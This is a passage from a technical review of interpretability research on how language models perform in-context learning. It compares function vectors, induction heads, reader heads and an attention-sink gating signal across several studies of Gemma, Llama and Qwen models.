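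The test covered six Gemma-2 and Llama-3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, five ordinary and five ambiguous tasks, and three prompt lengths. For the ambiguous tasks, it also covered two arrangements of the clear demonstrations. The table shows how many settings had a credit of at least 0.05.

| Credit of at least 0.05 for | Ambiguous tasks | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Routing only | 93 | 25 |
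| Content only | 3 | 5 |
| Both | 53 | 12 |
| Neither | 31 | 48 |
| All settings | 180 | 90 |

On ambiguous tasks, better routing helps in 146 of 180 settings. Better content helps in 56, and in nearly all of those better routing helps too. On ordinary tasks, contextualization often makes little difference to the vector. The "neither" category can include cases of harm, because a negative credit also falls below the threshold, and Wang and colleagues report that contextualized values sometimes make the vector worse.

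The values do change, though. When routing was held at its contextualized state, the function vectors built from isolated values and those built from contextualized values had cosine similarities of roughly 0.75 to 0.98. On ambiguous tasks, contextualized values usually moved the vector closer to the average vector for prompts with only clear demonstrations. Wang and colleagues don't know why this improves accuracy in some settings and reduces it in others.

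The result fits Bakalova and colleagues' patching experiments, where clear demonstrations became more useful after ambiguous ones. But it concerns a vector that researchers extract and inject, and a change that improves this vector might not improve the model's own few-shot answers by the same amount.

### Adding a constant

A country's name already suggests its capital as a possible answer, so a vector for that task might only need to make that answer slightly more likely. In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) chose a task that can't be inferred from the query alone. Every demonstration adds the same hidden constant k to a number, as in "12→15" and "40→43", and the query is another number. The inputs run from 1 to 100 and k from 1 to 30. After five demonstrations, Llama-3-8B-instruct answered 87 per cent of queries correctly.

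They also questioned the usual way of finding FV heads, which scores each head separately. They gave each of the model's 1,024 heads a coefficient between 0 and 1 and built a function vector from the weighted sum of the heads' average outputs. They then adjusted all the coefficients together to minimise the error on prompts without demonstrations. A penalty on the coefficients' total pushed most of them to zero, and only 33 heads had a final coefficient above 0.2.

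Summing the outputs of those 33 heads, without the coefficients, gave 85 per cent accuracy. The 33 heads with the highest individual scores, 13 of which were also in the first set, gave 31 per cent, and the top ten gave 5 per cent. On this task at least, the standard score misses heads that matter in combination. Wang and colleagues chose their FV heads by that score, which is a reason for some caution about their results.

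Many of the 33 heads could be doing something general, such as making the answer a number. To find out which ones carry k, Hu and colleagues replaced a head's task-specific output with its average over all 30 constants. This removes the head's information about k but keeps what it contributes for every constant. When they did this to all but three heads, two in layer 15 and one in layer 13, accuracy was still 79 per cent. Leaving two heads unchanged gave 61 per cent, and leaving only the best one gave 21 per cent, though multiplying that head's output by six raised accuracy to 85 per cent.

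So three heads carry enough information about k, provided that the others supply their average output. The model also has other sources of this information. When Hu and colleagues averaged out the same three heads in ordinary five-shot prompts, accuracy fell from 87 per cent but was still 43 per cent. Averaging out three other heads, chosen at random from the list, barely changed accuracy in 95 per cent of cases.

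In the base version of Llama-3.2 3B, injecting one head's average output multiplied by five gave 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 64 per cent for the five-shot prompt.

#### Six dimensions for k

Each head's output has 128 dimensions before it enters the residual stream, and each head has 30 average vectors, one for each constant. Six directions account for 97 per cent of the variation among these vectors. Keeping only those six directions in each of the three heads lowered accuracy only from 79 to 76 per cent.

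Hu and colleagues then rotated and rescaled these directions until a vector's position along each one followed a wave as k increased. The waves repeat every 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50 steps. A wave with period 10 has the same height at 3, 13 and 23, so it encodes only the last digit of k. The two slow waves, with periods 25 and 50, change little between neighbouring values of k, so they give its rough size. For 13, the four faster waves would indicate a number ending in 3, and the slow ones would place it in the teens.

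Six adjustable directions can fit many curves, so the causal test matters more than the fit. When Hu and colleagues kept only the four last-digit dimensions of a head, the model mostly got the last digit right, even when the whole answer was wrong. When they removed those dimensions, the model often got the last digit wrong, and these errors accounted for nearly all the wrong answers. Removing the period-2 direction, which should distinguish odd from even numbers, did not increase errors much.

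#### Where the heads get k, and how demonstrations compensate

A head's output at the last token is a sum over earlier positions t:

output = Σ αₜ · O V zₜ,

where αₜ is the attention weight, zₜ is the residual stream at t, and V and O are the matrices that turn the stream into a value and the value into an output. Hu and colleagues can therefore project each term onto the six dimensions and see which k it supports. In a prompt whose demonstrations used different constants, the signal was strongest at the label tokens, and each label supported its own demonstration's constant. The label in "12→15" supported 3.

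In the foo/bar task, the value at a label token mainly carries the label itself. Here, the value at "15" has to carry the difference between 15 and 12, so lower layers must have computed that difference at the label token before the heads read it. The published plots show this for one random prompt per model, so they illustrate the effect more than they measure it.

Hu and colleagues also looked at how the signals from different demonstrations vary together. Over 100 prompts for each constant, they measured how strongly each of the five label tokens pointed towards the right k, then correlated the five positions in pairs. In the most informative head, the negative correlations added up to −2.01 on average and the positive ones to 0.27, for a net total of −1.74. This is strongly negative, since the ten correlations among five quantities can't add up to less than −2.5. If we scale every signal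 to a variance of 1, the sum of the five signals has a variance of 5 − 2 × 1.74, or about 1.5, compared with 5 if the signals were independent.

They call this self-correction, because later demonstrations seem to make up for errors in the signal from earlier ones. The order is plausible, since only later positions can attend to earlier ones. But a correlation doesn't show that a weak signal causes a stronger one later, and these prompts contained no wrong constants for the model to correct. They measured something closer to compensation in strength. Damaging the signal at one label token and checking whether the signal at the next labels changes would be a more convincing test. The pattern also isn't general. In Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the three main heads shows it clearly, one shows a roughly even mix of positive and negative correlations, and the third shows mostly positive correlations.

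### Function induction

In off-by-one addition, the model also has to add a constant, but it must first work out the sum. For "3+3=", it needs to get 6 before it can add 1 to reach 7. Ye and colleagues used path patching in the nine-billion-parameter Gemma-2 and found three groups of attention heads responsible for the extra step.

| Group | Heads | Layers | Where they attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 8 | 29–38 | From each demonstration's answer to the equals sign before it |
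| Function induction heads | 6 | 25–39 | From the last equals sign to earlier answers |
| Consolidation heads | 4 | 40–41 | Mostly to the current token and the first token |

On this account, the model has already predicted the ordinary answer by the time it reaches an equals sign. After "1+1=" it predicts 2, but the next token is 3. At that answer token, the previous-token heads read the prediction from the equals sign and register the mismatch. At the end of the prompt, the function induction heads collect this information and add "+1" to the residual stream, and the consolidation heads help turn it into the final output.

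Replacing the outputs of the six function induction heads cut accuracy on the odd sums from 86 per cent to zero and brought back ordinary addition. The replacement outputs came from ordinary sums, so they could themselves have signalled ordinary addition. Ye and colleagues therefore repeated the test using either zeros or the heads' average outputs on ordinary sums, and got the same result. The result with zeros makes it unlikely that a signal in the replacement outputs caused the switch.

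The name comes from the resemblance to an induction head. Both mechanisms use previous-token heads followed by heads that read from the positions where the previous-token heads wrote. An induction head retrieves a particular token, which amounts to a constant, while Ye and colleagues think their heads retrieve a rule, f(x) = x + 1, which applies to sums that didn't appear in the demonstrations.

The resemblance has limits. In ordinary induction, the previous-token head changes the later head's keys, and therefore where that head attends. Ye and colleagues found their previous-token heads by patching values, so these heads change what the later ones copy. One of the six function induction heads is also in layer 25, before every previous-token head on the list, so it must get its information some other way. Ye and colleagues also say that their circuit doesn't perfectly meet the tests for faithfulness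 and completeness.

The evidence for what the heads write is better. Ye and colleagues took prompts such as "2=2" followed by "3=", where the model should repeat the number x, and added one head's output to the residual stream at the last equals sign. They did this for every digit and recorded which digits became more or less likely. One head in layer 39 made x + 1 more likely. Others made x less likely, made x − 1 less likely, or made all digits above x more likely. Nine heads together wrote the whole rule, which no single head did. Three of the nine had weaker effects than the other six.

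The same six heads also contribute to other shifts. Removing them greatly reduced accuracy when the answer letter in a multiple-choice question had to move one place along, and when every letter in a cipher had to move two places, although some ability remained on both tasks. The heads also contribute to addition in base 8. They can supply the shift that some sums require, but the model usually fails to apply it where it is needed. For example, 25 + 16 is 43 in base 8 instead of 41, so the last digit needs an extra 2, while 60 + 16 is 76 in both systems and needs no change. In tests on 100 sums of each kind, the model wrongly changed only 7 that needed no correction, but it made the right correction in just 14 of those that needed a new last digit and 16 of those that needed two new digits.

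#### Why these aren't the usual FV heads

Function induction heads resemble FV heads because they carry a task from the demonstrations to the end of the prompt, and their outputs still convey the task when added to another prompt. But in Llama-2 7B, Ye and colleagues found no overlap between their function induction heads, in layers 29 to 31, and the ten highest-scoring FV heads from Todd and colleagues' paper, in layers 9 to 16. Ye and colleagues suggest that function induction heads are a kind of FV head used only when a task has several steps and the last one happens in the late layers.

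The comparison can't settle this because the function vector (FV) heads were identified on Todd and colleagues' tasks, and nobody scored all the heads on off-by-one addition with both methods. Path patching to the output also tends to find heads near the output, while injecting vectors a third of the way up the network favors those that many later layers can still use.

Hu and colleagues' results offer some support. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, adding k to a number already in the prompt depends mainly on heads in layers 13 and 15. In the base version of the same model, adding one to a sum depends on function induction heads in layers 23 and 26. Both tasks need a constant from the demonstrations, but only the second requires the model to finish an addition first. Its heads are in later layers, as Ye and colleagues' explanation predicts, though the difference in methods could account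 for part of the gap.

### Does a task have one vector?

If a function vector represents a relation such as "opposite of", it should stay much the same when the prompt's format changes. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this with seven relations, including antonyms, plurals, and cause and effect. They presented each relation as English word pairs, as word pairs partly or wholly in French or Spanish, and as multiple-choice questions in English. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion.

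For the same relation, function vectors from word pairs were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice questions. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, vectors from the same question type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, so the vectors depended much more on the format than on the relation. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) had similarly found that function vectors from word pairs grouped by relation across two languages, while those from multiple-choice questions all fell into one group, whatever the relation.

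Opiełka and colleagues then tried the vectors on prompts that mix two tasks. Each prompt gives three antonym pairs, two translations from English to French, and then a new word, which the model normally translates. For "salty", the 70-billion-parameter Llama gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49 per cent and "sweet" only 2 per cent. The researchers added an antonym vector from each format and recorded which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points. The last column shows the results for concept vectors, a different kind of vector that they propose.

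| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English pairs | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French pairs | " su" +31, " dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The two fragments in the French row begin French words for "sweet", such as "sucré" and "doux". The function vector from French prompts therefore carried both the relation and the language. The vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly carried the instruction to open a bracket, because answers in that format start with one.

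This counts against treating a function vector as the model's abstract representation of a relation. It is weaker evidence against the claim that function vectors drive few-shot answers, because a multiple-choice prompt requires a different next token, and a vector that guides what later layers produce should change accordingly. The objection also doesn't apply to the additive results, because Wang and colleagues compared vectors within one format.

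To find concept vectors, Opiełka and colleagues looked for heads whose outputs are similar when two prompts share a relation, even if the prompts' formats differ. For each head, they calculated the similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts, then ranked the heads by how well those similarities matched a table of which pairs shared a relation. A concept vector is the sum of the top heads' outputs. These heads are in similar layers to the FV heads, but few are the same. The top five on the two lists had no head in common in any of the four models, and the top twenty shared at most four.

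Concept vectors group by relation much more than function vectors do, but that is weak evidence because the researchers chose the heads for that property. Steering is a fairer test because they didn't choose the heads for their steering effects. In the steering tests, concept vectors generally had smaller effects than function vectors when the formats matched. When Opiełka and colleagues patched activations from one format into another, they found the same FV heads again and not the concept heads. On prompts without demonstrations, concept vectors did very little. They can shift the model toward one of two relations that the prompt already demonstrates, but unlike function vectors, they can't replace the demonstrations.

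## Whether the query looks up similar demonstrations

A function vector supplies the last position of the prompt with a representation of the task. A model could also answer without representing the task, by finding the demonstrations most like the query and copying their labels. For "I would not go back to that place", it would only need to find the complaints about the soup and the heating and copy their label, "bar". This section calls that strategy lookup. In the alternative, called task application, the last position receives a rule and applies it to the query.

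Lookup can't complete the list of capitals by itself, because "Lima" isn't in the prompt to copy. Task application could in principle handle both prompts, since "complaints are bar and pleasant sentences are foo" is also a rule.

The two accounts predict different results when the demonstrations change but the task doesn't. Suppose Chile and Santiago replace Kenya and Nairobi in the list of capitals. If the model only needs the rule, the swap should hardly matter, because any correct pair shows the same rule. If it looks for demonstrations like the query, the final tab should attend more to "Santiago" than it did to "Nairobi", because Chile resembles Peru more than Kenya does.

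A coarser lookup might match only on class, such as complaint or pleasant sentence. Replacing one complaint with another would then change nothing, so telling the accounts apart takes a more drastic intervention. The labels in the foo/bar prompt run bar, foo, foo, bar. A second prompt could teach the same pairing in the order foo, bar, bar, foo. The intervention moves the keys at its four label tokens into the first prompt and leaves the first prompt's values in place. A lookup head whose query matches complaints would then attend to the second and third labels and copy the wrong label, "foo". A head that collects the rule from all four values should be unaffected.

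### Early evidence for lookup

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, proposed a lookup of this kind for foo/bar prompts in two older open models, Llama-7B and GPT-J. In each model they found six heads that favoured "foo" and six that favoured "bar". The heads' value vectors at the label tokens carried the labels, and how much the heads attended to those tokens depended on the prompt. Swapping "foo" and "bar" in Llama's prompts reduced the foo heads' attention to "foo" tokens by 22 per cent and more than doubled their attention to "bar" tokens. Yu and Ananiadou hypothesised that the query and key matrices of these heads compute how similar the last position is to each label position.

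In their best-known result, disabling these few heads cut accuracy from 87.6 to 24.4 per cent, averaged over only the cases where the disabled heads favoured the correct label. When the correct answer was "bar", disabling Llama's foo heads raised accuracy from 89.0 to 99.2 per cent. So the intervention mostly made the model less likely to output one of the words, which is different from losing the ability to match sentences. A model could also have scored 100 per cent by repeating the latest label, because the last two of the four demonstrations in each prompt always had the correct label.

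In Cho and colleagues' account, lookup is the last step. The model first encodes each sentence at its colon and merges the encoding into the label token. At the final colon, it compares its encoding of the query with these merged representations and copies the similar ones. The comparison uses only a task-relevant part of the vector, so the same sentence could match on sentiment in one prompt and on topic in another. They also found that encodings at nearby positions are more alike, even when the texts differ, which would bias the lookup towards recent demonstrations. Bakalova and colleagues' objection to evidence from similarity and probes applies here too.

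### Reader heads

Gao and Gao tested lookup more directly. The matching demonstrations could appear anywhere in their prompts, and reordering the demonstrations did not change the average margin. They counted about ninety reader heads in the upper layers of Qwen3-4B. These heads attend from the final arrow to the label tokens, and more strongly to labels whose sentences have the same class as the query. Gao and Gao describe them as induction heads that match on a class instead of a token.

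Removing twenty readers together lowered the average margin by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads changed it by +0.02. The intact model's average margin on twelve-demonstration prompts was about 0.68 nats, so the loss was about as large as the model's whole preference for the right label.

Removing the readers shows that they matter, and patching shows that they also carry information about which sentence goes with which label. Changing the class of one demonstration's sentence lowered the margin on rare-word labels by 1.80 nats, and patching in only the twenty readers' outputs reproduced 60 per cent of that fall. As described earlier, replacing a sentence with another of the same class had almost no average effect. The lookup is therefore of the coarser kind. Judging by the average answer, a complaint about a hotel seems to match a complaint about soup about as well as it matches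 one about another hotel.

### A formula for the readers' attention

Gao and Gao derive how much attention a reader should give to the matching labels from the softmax itself. To simplify the sum of exponentials in its denominator, suppose a prompt has N label tokens, and n of them follow sentences of the query's class. All matching labels get the same score L. The other labels get a score of 0, which costs no generality because adding a constant to every score leaves the weights unchanged. The first token, which serves as the attention sink, gets a score S, and the exponentials for all remaining positions add up to R. The matching labels then contribute n·e^L to the sum, the other labels N − n, and the sink e^S. The share of attention that goes to the matching labels is

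m = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + R + e^S).

The constants L, S and R belong to the head, while n and N depend on the prompt. R and e^S appear only as a sum, so measurements of m can't separate them, and each head effectively has two adjustable constants.

Take an invented head with e^L = 9, so that L is about 2.2, and R + e^S = 12. The formula gives:

| Prompt | n | N | Calculation | Share on matching labels |
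|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 demonstrations, 2 classes | 6 | 12 | 54 / (54 + 6 + 12) | 75% |
| 12 demonstrations, 3 classes | 4 | 12 | 36 / (36 + 8 + 12) | 64% |
| 12 demonstrations, 6 classes | 2 | 12 | 18 / (18 + 10 + 12) | 45% |
| 4 demonstrations, 4 classes | 1 | 4 | 9 / (9 + 3 + 12) | 38% |
| 18 demonstrations, 2 classes | 9 | 18 | 81 / (81 + 9 + 12) | 79% |

The first and third rows resemble real measurements. Qwen's sharpest readers put 60 to 80 per cent of their attention on the matching labels with two classes, and about 45 per cent with six.

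Gao and Gao fitted the constants on twelve-demonstration prompts with two, three, four or six classes. Among heads that give the labels at least 3 per cent of their attention, the formula came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama-3.2-3B. This was an easy test because the two free constants had to fit only four values of n. Many of these heads also give the matching labels just a few per cent of their attention, so a prediction would have to be far off to miss by 0.1.

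They then kept the same constants and predicted the attention on prompts with only one demonstration per class, as in the fourth row. The median error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama, and the predictions were within 0.1 for 69 per cent of heads in Qwen and 83 per cent in Llama. The formula does reasonably well on these prompts, which weren't used to fit it.

The prediction failed on prompts with eighteen demonstrations. Gao and Gao had decided in advance that a median error below 0.07 would count as success, but the median errors were 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama. More than 90% of heads gave the matching labels less attention than predicted.

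According to the formula, adding matching labels should reduce the sink's share of attention. If the 12 units in the example all belonged to the sink, its share would fall from 17 per cent with six matching labels to 12 per cent with nine. In the real models, the sink's share barely changes. Qwen's sharpest reader heads give the sink 34 to 36 per cent at both prompt lengths, whatever the number of matching labels. A head that gives the sink this much can't also give 80 per cent to the matching labels, so the published ranges must partly describe different heads. The matching labels' total share barely changes either. One head in layer 29 gives them 18 per cent when there are six and 19 per cent when there are nine, so each label gets less.

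A longer prompt also has more words and arrows, which should increase R. That could help explain why the matching labels gain so little, but the added competition should also shrink the sink's share, and it doesn't. Gao and Gao have no explanation for these fixed budgets. The case for lookup depends on the patches rather than the formula. The patches show that the class at the label tokens and the class of the query both affect the answer.

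### Two heads that encode the query's class

To look up similar demonstrations, the model would need something to search with. Gao and Gao replaced the query sentence with one from the other class, which lowered Qwen's margin by 1.33 nats. They then ran the original prompt and patched in activations from the changed prompt at the final arrow. Patching the attention outputs of layers 21 to 29 reproduced 1.10 nats of the fall. Patching only two heads, head 10 in layer 22 and head 26 in layer 23, reproduced 0.53 nats, or 40 per cent of the fall, whereas random pairs from the same layers reproduced less than 0.05 nats.

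The direction these two heads write is almost perpendicular to the class direction that the writer heads store at the label tokens, with a cosine similarity of 0.07. A reader head can still match the two if its query and key matrices map them to similar directions.

To check that they do, Gao and Gao found, for each reader in layers 24 to 29, the direction at the arrow that would raise its score for one class of key over the other. These directions span a small subspace of the residual stream. This subspace contains 64 per cent of the squared length of what the two heads write, compared with 4 per cent for a random subspace of the same size.

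The final check tested which later components use the signal. Holding the attention queries of layers 24 to 29 at their intact values shrank the effect of patching the two heads from 0.53 nats to 0.14, and holding those of layers 24 to 35 shrank it to 0.04. Almost all of the effect therefore comes from changing where later heads attend, as lookup requires. Holding only the last MLPs increased the effect to 0.66 nats, so in the intact model they counteract it.

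The remaining 60 per cent of the query's effect comes from outside this pair. In the other two models, the effect is spread over more heads, with no comparable pair.

### Why so many weak readers

A typical reader only slightly favours the right class. It scores matching labels 0.2 to 0.4 nats higher than the others, while the scores of individual labels vary by about 0.5 nats. A difference of 0.3 nats gives a label about 1.35 times as much attention.

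Gao and Gao argue that the model needs many readers because each has too little effect on the output, not because their preferences are weak. No head in Qwen directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 nats requires at least seven heads. Reversing the query's class can change a head's contribution from +0.2 to −0.2, so a swing of 1.3 nats requires at least four. In practice, 14 heads supply half of the swing and 46 supply 80 per cent.

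The arithmetic is right, but it covers the heads that write directly to the logits, most of which aren't readers. When the query's class changes, attention in the last six layers directly accounts for 1.12 of the 1.33 nats, and the readers for 0.36. The last MLPs partly offset these contributions. The readers mostly pass what they copy to later components, and the limit of 0.2 nats doesn't bound a reader's effect through those components.

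Increasing the output of a few readers does not make up for losing the rest, which suggests that low output is not the whole problem. When Gao and Gao doubled the output of three readers, the margin on rare-word labels rose by 0.40 nats, against 0.04 for three random heads. Removing the other seventeen readers lowered the margin by 0.89 nats, and multiplying the output of the three by four still left it 0.46 nats short. On symbol labels, this recovered almost nothing, and multiplying by eight made matters worse. Gao and Gao conclude that the other readers carry information that these three lack, but they leave open why training spread it out. Part of the reason may be that averaging across heads reduces errors. A head whose preference is smaller than the variation in its scores will often favour the wrong label on a single prompt, but many such heads are more reliable together if their errors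 differ.

### Exchanging keys and queries between valid prompts

Bakalova and colleagues tested whether attention in Gemma-2 depends on the particular demonstrations, using their five tasks. They worked within the reduced circuits described earlier and changed only how the final tab reads from the outputs. In one test they took the keys at the outputs from another correct prompt for the same task, with different words. In the other they took the final tab's query vectors from such a prompt. The values stayed the same. These are the results with ten demonstrations:

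| Task | Circuit unchanged | Keys from another prompt | Queries from another prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| Capitals | 80% | 81% | 81% |
| Copying | 96% | 98% | 96% |
| Capitalisation | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Sport | 87% | 91% | 87% |

No result changed by more than four points, and with three demonstrations, none changed by more than three points. With 100 queries per task, chance could easily produce differences this small. Other routes can't have compensated, because the reduced circuit already excluded most of them.

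Bakalova and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't attend preferentially to demonstrations that resemble the query, but their test supports only the claim that such a preference makes no difference to accuracy. If every capital's value carries the same information about the task, the final tab can read from any of them with the same result. The model might still attend more to "Santiago" than to "Nairobi" for a query about Peru. Ruling that out would require comparing the attention weights with the similarity between countries.

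The exchange also never changed a demonstration's class. Every input in the capitals task is a country, so the new keys were still keys of capitals that follow countries. A head that matches on class would behave as before, as it does in Gao and Gao's prompts when one complaint replaces another. The result is evidence against a search for the most similar individual demonstration, but it doesn't conflict with Gao and Gao's readers.

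The sports task gives better evidence that these tasks don't rely on copying from similar examples. Many athletes share a sport, so the answer may well be in the prompt. With mismatched pairs, copying the sport of a similar athlete should have produced many wrong answers. But this was the only task on which the circuit still worked with such pairs, keeping more than 90 per cent of the full model's accuracy.

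### FV heads against induction heads

Induction heads do something close to lookup, and function vectors (FVs) do something close to task application, so removing each kind of head seems to be a way to compare the two accounts. Yin and Steinhardt did this in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how much each head attended to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current one. To find FV heads, they used Todd and colleagues' score, averaged over many tasks. They then replaced the outputs of the top-ranked heads, from 1 to 20 per cent of all heads, with averages, and measured accuracy on 19 other tasks with ten demonstrations each.

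Removing FV heads did more damage than removing induction heads in every model, though only slightly more in the smallest, and the gap grew with model size. Removing induction heads also did more damage than removing random heads, but induction heads and FV heads are related. Few heads are in the top 2 per cent on both scores (none in seven of the models, and 5 to 15 per cent of the group in the rest), but a typical FV head ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and a typical induction head ranks about as high on the FV score. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test, sparing the top 2 per cent of FV heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing the remaining FV heads still did a lot of damage.

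Crosbie and Shutova had reached the opposite conclusion in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024). They studied Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to label four letters "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" otherwise. In another, the label depended on the kinds of words in a pair, such as a fruit and an animal. In one experiment, they removed the heads with the highest induction scores. In a separate one, they left those heads in place but blocked each token from attending to tokens that had followed similar ones. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3-8B with ten demonstrations.

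| Intervention | Repeated letters | Word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 99.4% |
| Top 1% of induction heads removed | 59.7% | 96.2% |
| Their induction pattern blocked | 65.3% | 97.3% |
| Random 1% removed | 85.9% | 99.3% |
| Top 3% of induction heads removed | 51.5% | 69.4% |
| Their induction pattern blocked | 58.7% | 82.2% |
| Random 3% removed | 79.7% | 98.3% |

The choice of metric explains part of the wider disagreement. Yin and Steinhardt also used Olsson and colleagues' measure, the fall in prediction error over a text, and found that induction heads mattered more than FV heads in models with more than 345 million parameters. The gap was smaller in larger models. But this explanation doesn't apply to Crosbie and Shutova's results, because they measured few-shot accuracy, as Yin and Steinhardt did.

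Crosbie and Shutova didn't spare heads with high FV scores, so some of the damage may come from heads that act as both induction and FV heads. Blocking the induction attention pattern did most of the damage without removing the heads, but this doesn't rule out overlap. At the final colon of a prompt, the blocked pattern covers the tokens that followed earlier colons, which are the labels. Blocking attention to them would also stop an FV head from reading the demonstrations.

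Another problem with the letter task is that a model has to detect the repetition in "X H X H" before it can label it, and detecting repetition is what induction heads do. Removing them may have impaired how the model processes the query without affecting how it finds the label. The word pairs avoid this problem. Crosbie and Shutova also made sure that no demonstration shared its first word and kinds of word with the query, so exact copying wouldn't work. On that task, removing 1 per cent of the heads lowered the score by only three points with ten demonstrations, but by eleven with five. Removing 3 per cent lowered it by thirty.

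Yin and Steinhardt's comparison isn't neutral either, because their ranking of FV heads already measures something close to the outcome. They ranked FV heads by how much those heads raise the probability of correct few-shot answers, but ranked induction heads by their attention on random tokens. They used different tasks for the ranking and the test, which avoids fitting the ranking to the test tasks but doesn't remove the FV heads' advantage. Also, when a head scores highly on both rankings, sparing it from removal can't show which of its two functions the model needed.

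Neither ranking is designed to find Gao and Gao's readers. A reader copies "foo" on some prompts and "bar" on others, so its average output, which the FV score relies on, would favour neither label. Its FV score would therefore be low even if the model couldn't do the task without it. The induction score depends on exact repetition, which readers don't need. When Gao and Gao removed the sixteen heads with the highest induction scores from Llama-3.2-3B, the margin rose by about a nat. Comparing FV heads with induction heads can't settle whether the model looks up similar demonstrations.

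### Does the type of task explain the difference?

Most of the evidence for lookup comes from tasks with arbitrary labels, while most of the evidence for task application comes from relations the model learned in training. Bakalova and colleagues suggest that this difference explains their disagreement with Cho and colleagues, who used only sentence classification. This is plausible because the model can learn capitals in training but has to get the meaning of an arbitrary label like "foo" from the prompt.

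Cho and colleagues' tasks don't clearly belong on either side. Their labels were mostly meaningful words such as "positive", so the model could have relied on what it had learned in training. Gao and Gao's results on prompts with "animal" and "food" as labels suggest that a model may use both the demonstrations and the labels' meanings at once. They estimate that slightly more than half of Qwen's margin on those prompts comes from the demonstrations, and that the rest comes from the meanings of the words and mostly bypasses the circuit they traced.

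The studies also differ in their models and measures. Accuracy stays the same when the margin changes too little to alter the answer. Most importantly, Gao and Gao changed the class of a sentence or query, while Bakalova and colleagues exchanged one valid example for another. The type of task is the most plausible explanation, but the difference in interventions could have produced much the same results.

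A decisive experiment would use the same model and the same inputs for both types of task. Each prompt could list four European and four Asian countries in mixed order, followed by a query such as Spain. The outputs would be capitals in one version and "foo" for Europe and "bar" for Asia in the other, once the researchers had checked that the model can learn that pairing. They would then replace the keys that the final position reads at the outputs, without changing the values or the query. One set of replacement keys would come from a prompt with the same continent as the original at each position, and another from a prompt with the continents reversed.

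If the result depends on the type of task, the reversed keys should make the foo/bar margin favour the wrong label but barely change the margin for "Madrid" over another capital. Matching keys should change nothing in either version. If the model applies a rule in both versions, the reversed keys should have little effect in either. The attention weights would also show whether the final position attends more to European countries in the capitals version without this affecting the answer. To test whether the two tasks use separate heads, one could then remove the readers found on the foo/bar version and, separately, the FV heads found on the capitals version, running both versions each time.

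## What it means for demonstrations to activate a later circuit

Every attention head runs on every prompt, so demonstrations can "activate" reader heads or FV heads only by changing what those heads do or how much that affects the answer. "Activate" can refer to at least three different changes.

| Meaning | The heads beforehand | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gating | Their attention goes somewhere unhelpful | A separate signal that frees the heads when researchers add it and stops them when they remove it |
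| Strengthening | They do the right computation, but too weakly to decide the answer | The same heads lead at every number of demonstrations, and their effects grow |
| Recruitment | Removing them makes no difference | Removing them starts to matter, by more than growth in the margin explains |

These cases can look alike in practice. Softmax never gives a position a weight of exactly zero, so a head behind a closed gate still passes on a faint signal, which gets stronger when the gate opens. The mechanism counts as a gate only if whatever frees the head is separate from the information the head copies. Similarly, a head whose effect grows from 0.01 to 0.05 nats will look recruited if the threshold for counting an effect is 0.03 nats.

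### A gate that opens when a label repeats

Gao and Gao found a gate in Qwen3-4B by measuring how accuracy depends on repetition. With one demonstration per class, the model gives the right label about 20 per cent of the time. Accuracy rises to between 60 and 80 per cent with two demonstrations per class, and to 96 per cent with six. This rise could have many causes, but the model can also retrieve a label that appears only once, as long as other labels in the prompt repeat, which suggests a signal about the prompt as a whole.

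To isolate that signal, they used prompts with four demonstrations. In one version, two labels appear twice each, for example foo, bar, bar, foo. In its twin, new labels replace the last two, giving foo, bar, vex, baz, so nothing repeats. By comparing the twins, they traced the following steps:

1. In the early layers, the sixteen duplicate-token heads described earlier mark each label token that repeats a previous one.
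2. In layers 20 to 23, pooling heads at the final arrow attend about evenly to all the label tokens and collect these marks. Patching the pooling heads' values from the twin reproduces 93 to 100 per cent of the difference in the signal, while patching their keys reproduces 3 to 10 per cent.
3. By layer 23, the residual stream at the final arrow holds the result along a single direction, which they call g. The stream measures about +18 along g when labels repeat and −21 when they don't.
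4. The readers' queries pick up g, which lowers their score for the attention sink at the first token.

Removing the sixteen duplicate-token heads lowered the signal on repeated-label prompts from +18.3 to −0.3, about halfway to its value on prompts without repeats. Removing sixteen random heads changed the signal by at most 0.7, and removing the sixteen heads with the highest induction scores changed it by about 4. Gao and Gao don't know what causes the other half of the difference between the two kinds of prompts. The duplicate-token heads' contribution is also uncertain, because removing them in a later experiment lowered the signal only from +18 to +13.

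### What lowering the sink's score does

Adding g to prompts without repeated labels lowered the sink's score, relative to the matching label's, by 1.75, 3.25 and 3.65 nats in three of the sharpest readers. Random directions of the same length changed this relative score by no more than 0.2 nats. In an invented head reading a prompt with four labels, one of which matches the query, lowering the sink's score by 3.25 nats would multiply its term in the softmax sum by exp(−3.25), or about 0.039, shrinking it from 178 to 6.9.

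| Position | exp(score) before | Weight before | exp(score) after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching label | 10 | 5% | 10 | 35% |
| Three other labels | 3 | 1.5% | 3 | 10% |
| All remaining positions | 9 | 4.5% | 9 | 31% |
| First token (sink) | 178 | 89% | 6.9 | 24% |

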